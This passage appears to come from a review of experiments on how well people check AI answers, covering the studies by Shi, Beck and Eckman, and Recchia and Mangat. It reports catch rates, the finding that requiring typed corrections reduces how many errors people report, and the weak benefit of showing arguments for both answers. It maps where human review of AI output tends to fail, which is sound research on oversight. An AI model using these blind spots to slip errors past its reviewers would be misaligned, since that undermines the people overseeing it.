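Shi and colleagues found a similar problem with two other kinds of help. One showed three possible answers with reasons, in random order and without confidence scores. The other broke the question into parts and filled in those the AI was confident about. The table shows how often the majority answer was right on items that the AI model got wrong on its own.

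| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three possible answers (Sonnet) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Question broken into parts (Gemini) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On items the model got right, people's accuracy rose by 7 and 12 points, so overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers did not treat this as a randomized comparison, and the model's answer when alone could differ from the advice people saw. Still, both falls in accuracy are large. On one set of factual questions, the software filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed the AI's work instead of contributing their own.

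### The effort of rejecting an answer

A reviewer who finds an error often has to fix it as well. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether this extra work affects how many errors people report. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with one extracted figure and no confidence score, and marked the figure as correct or incorrect. Half the people also had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect.

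People who had to type a correction rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but the gain disappeared after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants. A team that tracked only accuracy would not notice that more errors got through when corrections were required. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them.

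The AI's first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, but both groups did about equally well on the remaining seven. A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants didn't improve accuracy. People with more favourable attitudes to AI accepted more wrong figures.

The kind of error mattered far more. People caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to apply the reporting rules, for example to check whether a figure covered the whole company. The instructions listed these rules at the bottom of every screen.

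### Arguments for both answers

Software can show the case for each side instead of only the AI's preferred answer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 192 people, who each answered four hard questions about law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, each with two possible answers. The AI was right on three of each person's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually right.

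Participants first gave their own answer and then questioned a chatbot. Before the conversation, half of them read arguments that the AI had written for both answers. This group was right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but the difference was not significant. The AI alone was right 75% of the time.

On the questions the AI got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate (p < .001). This result was exploratory and needs confirmation. The two groups together answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, a catch rate of 37.5%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from its replies.

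Other experiments were less encouraging. In Jain's experiment, arguments for opposing verdicts neither helped nor misled people. When Shi's participants saw three possible answers and the AI's first choice was wrong, they picked the right alternative in only 11% of cases on a lie detection test and 16% on a test about people's feelings and values in conversation.

More time for research did not solve the problem either. In a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 similar questions, with about 20 minutes of online research for each. All saw the AI's answer and reasoning first, and half also got an AI-written list of points to check. Those with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, while the AI was again right 75% of the time. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones. Auditors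 who see the AI's answer before they start could also become more confident in wrong answers.
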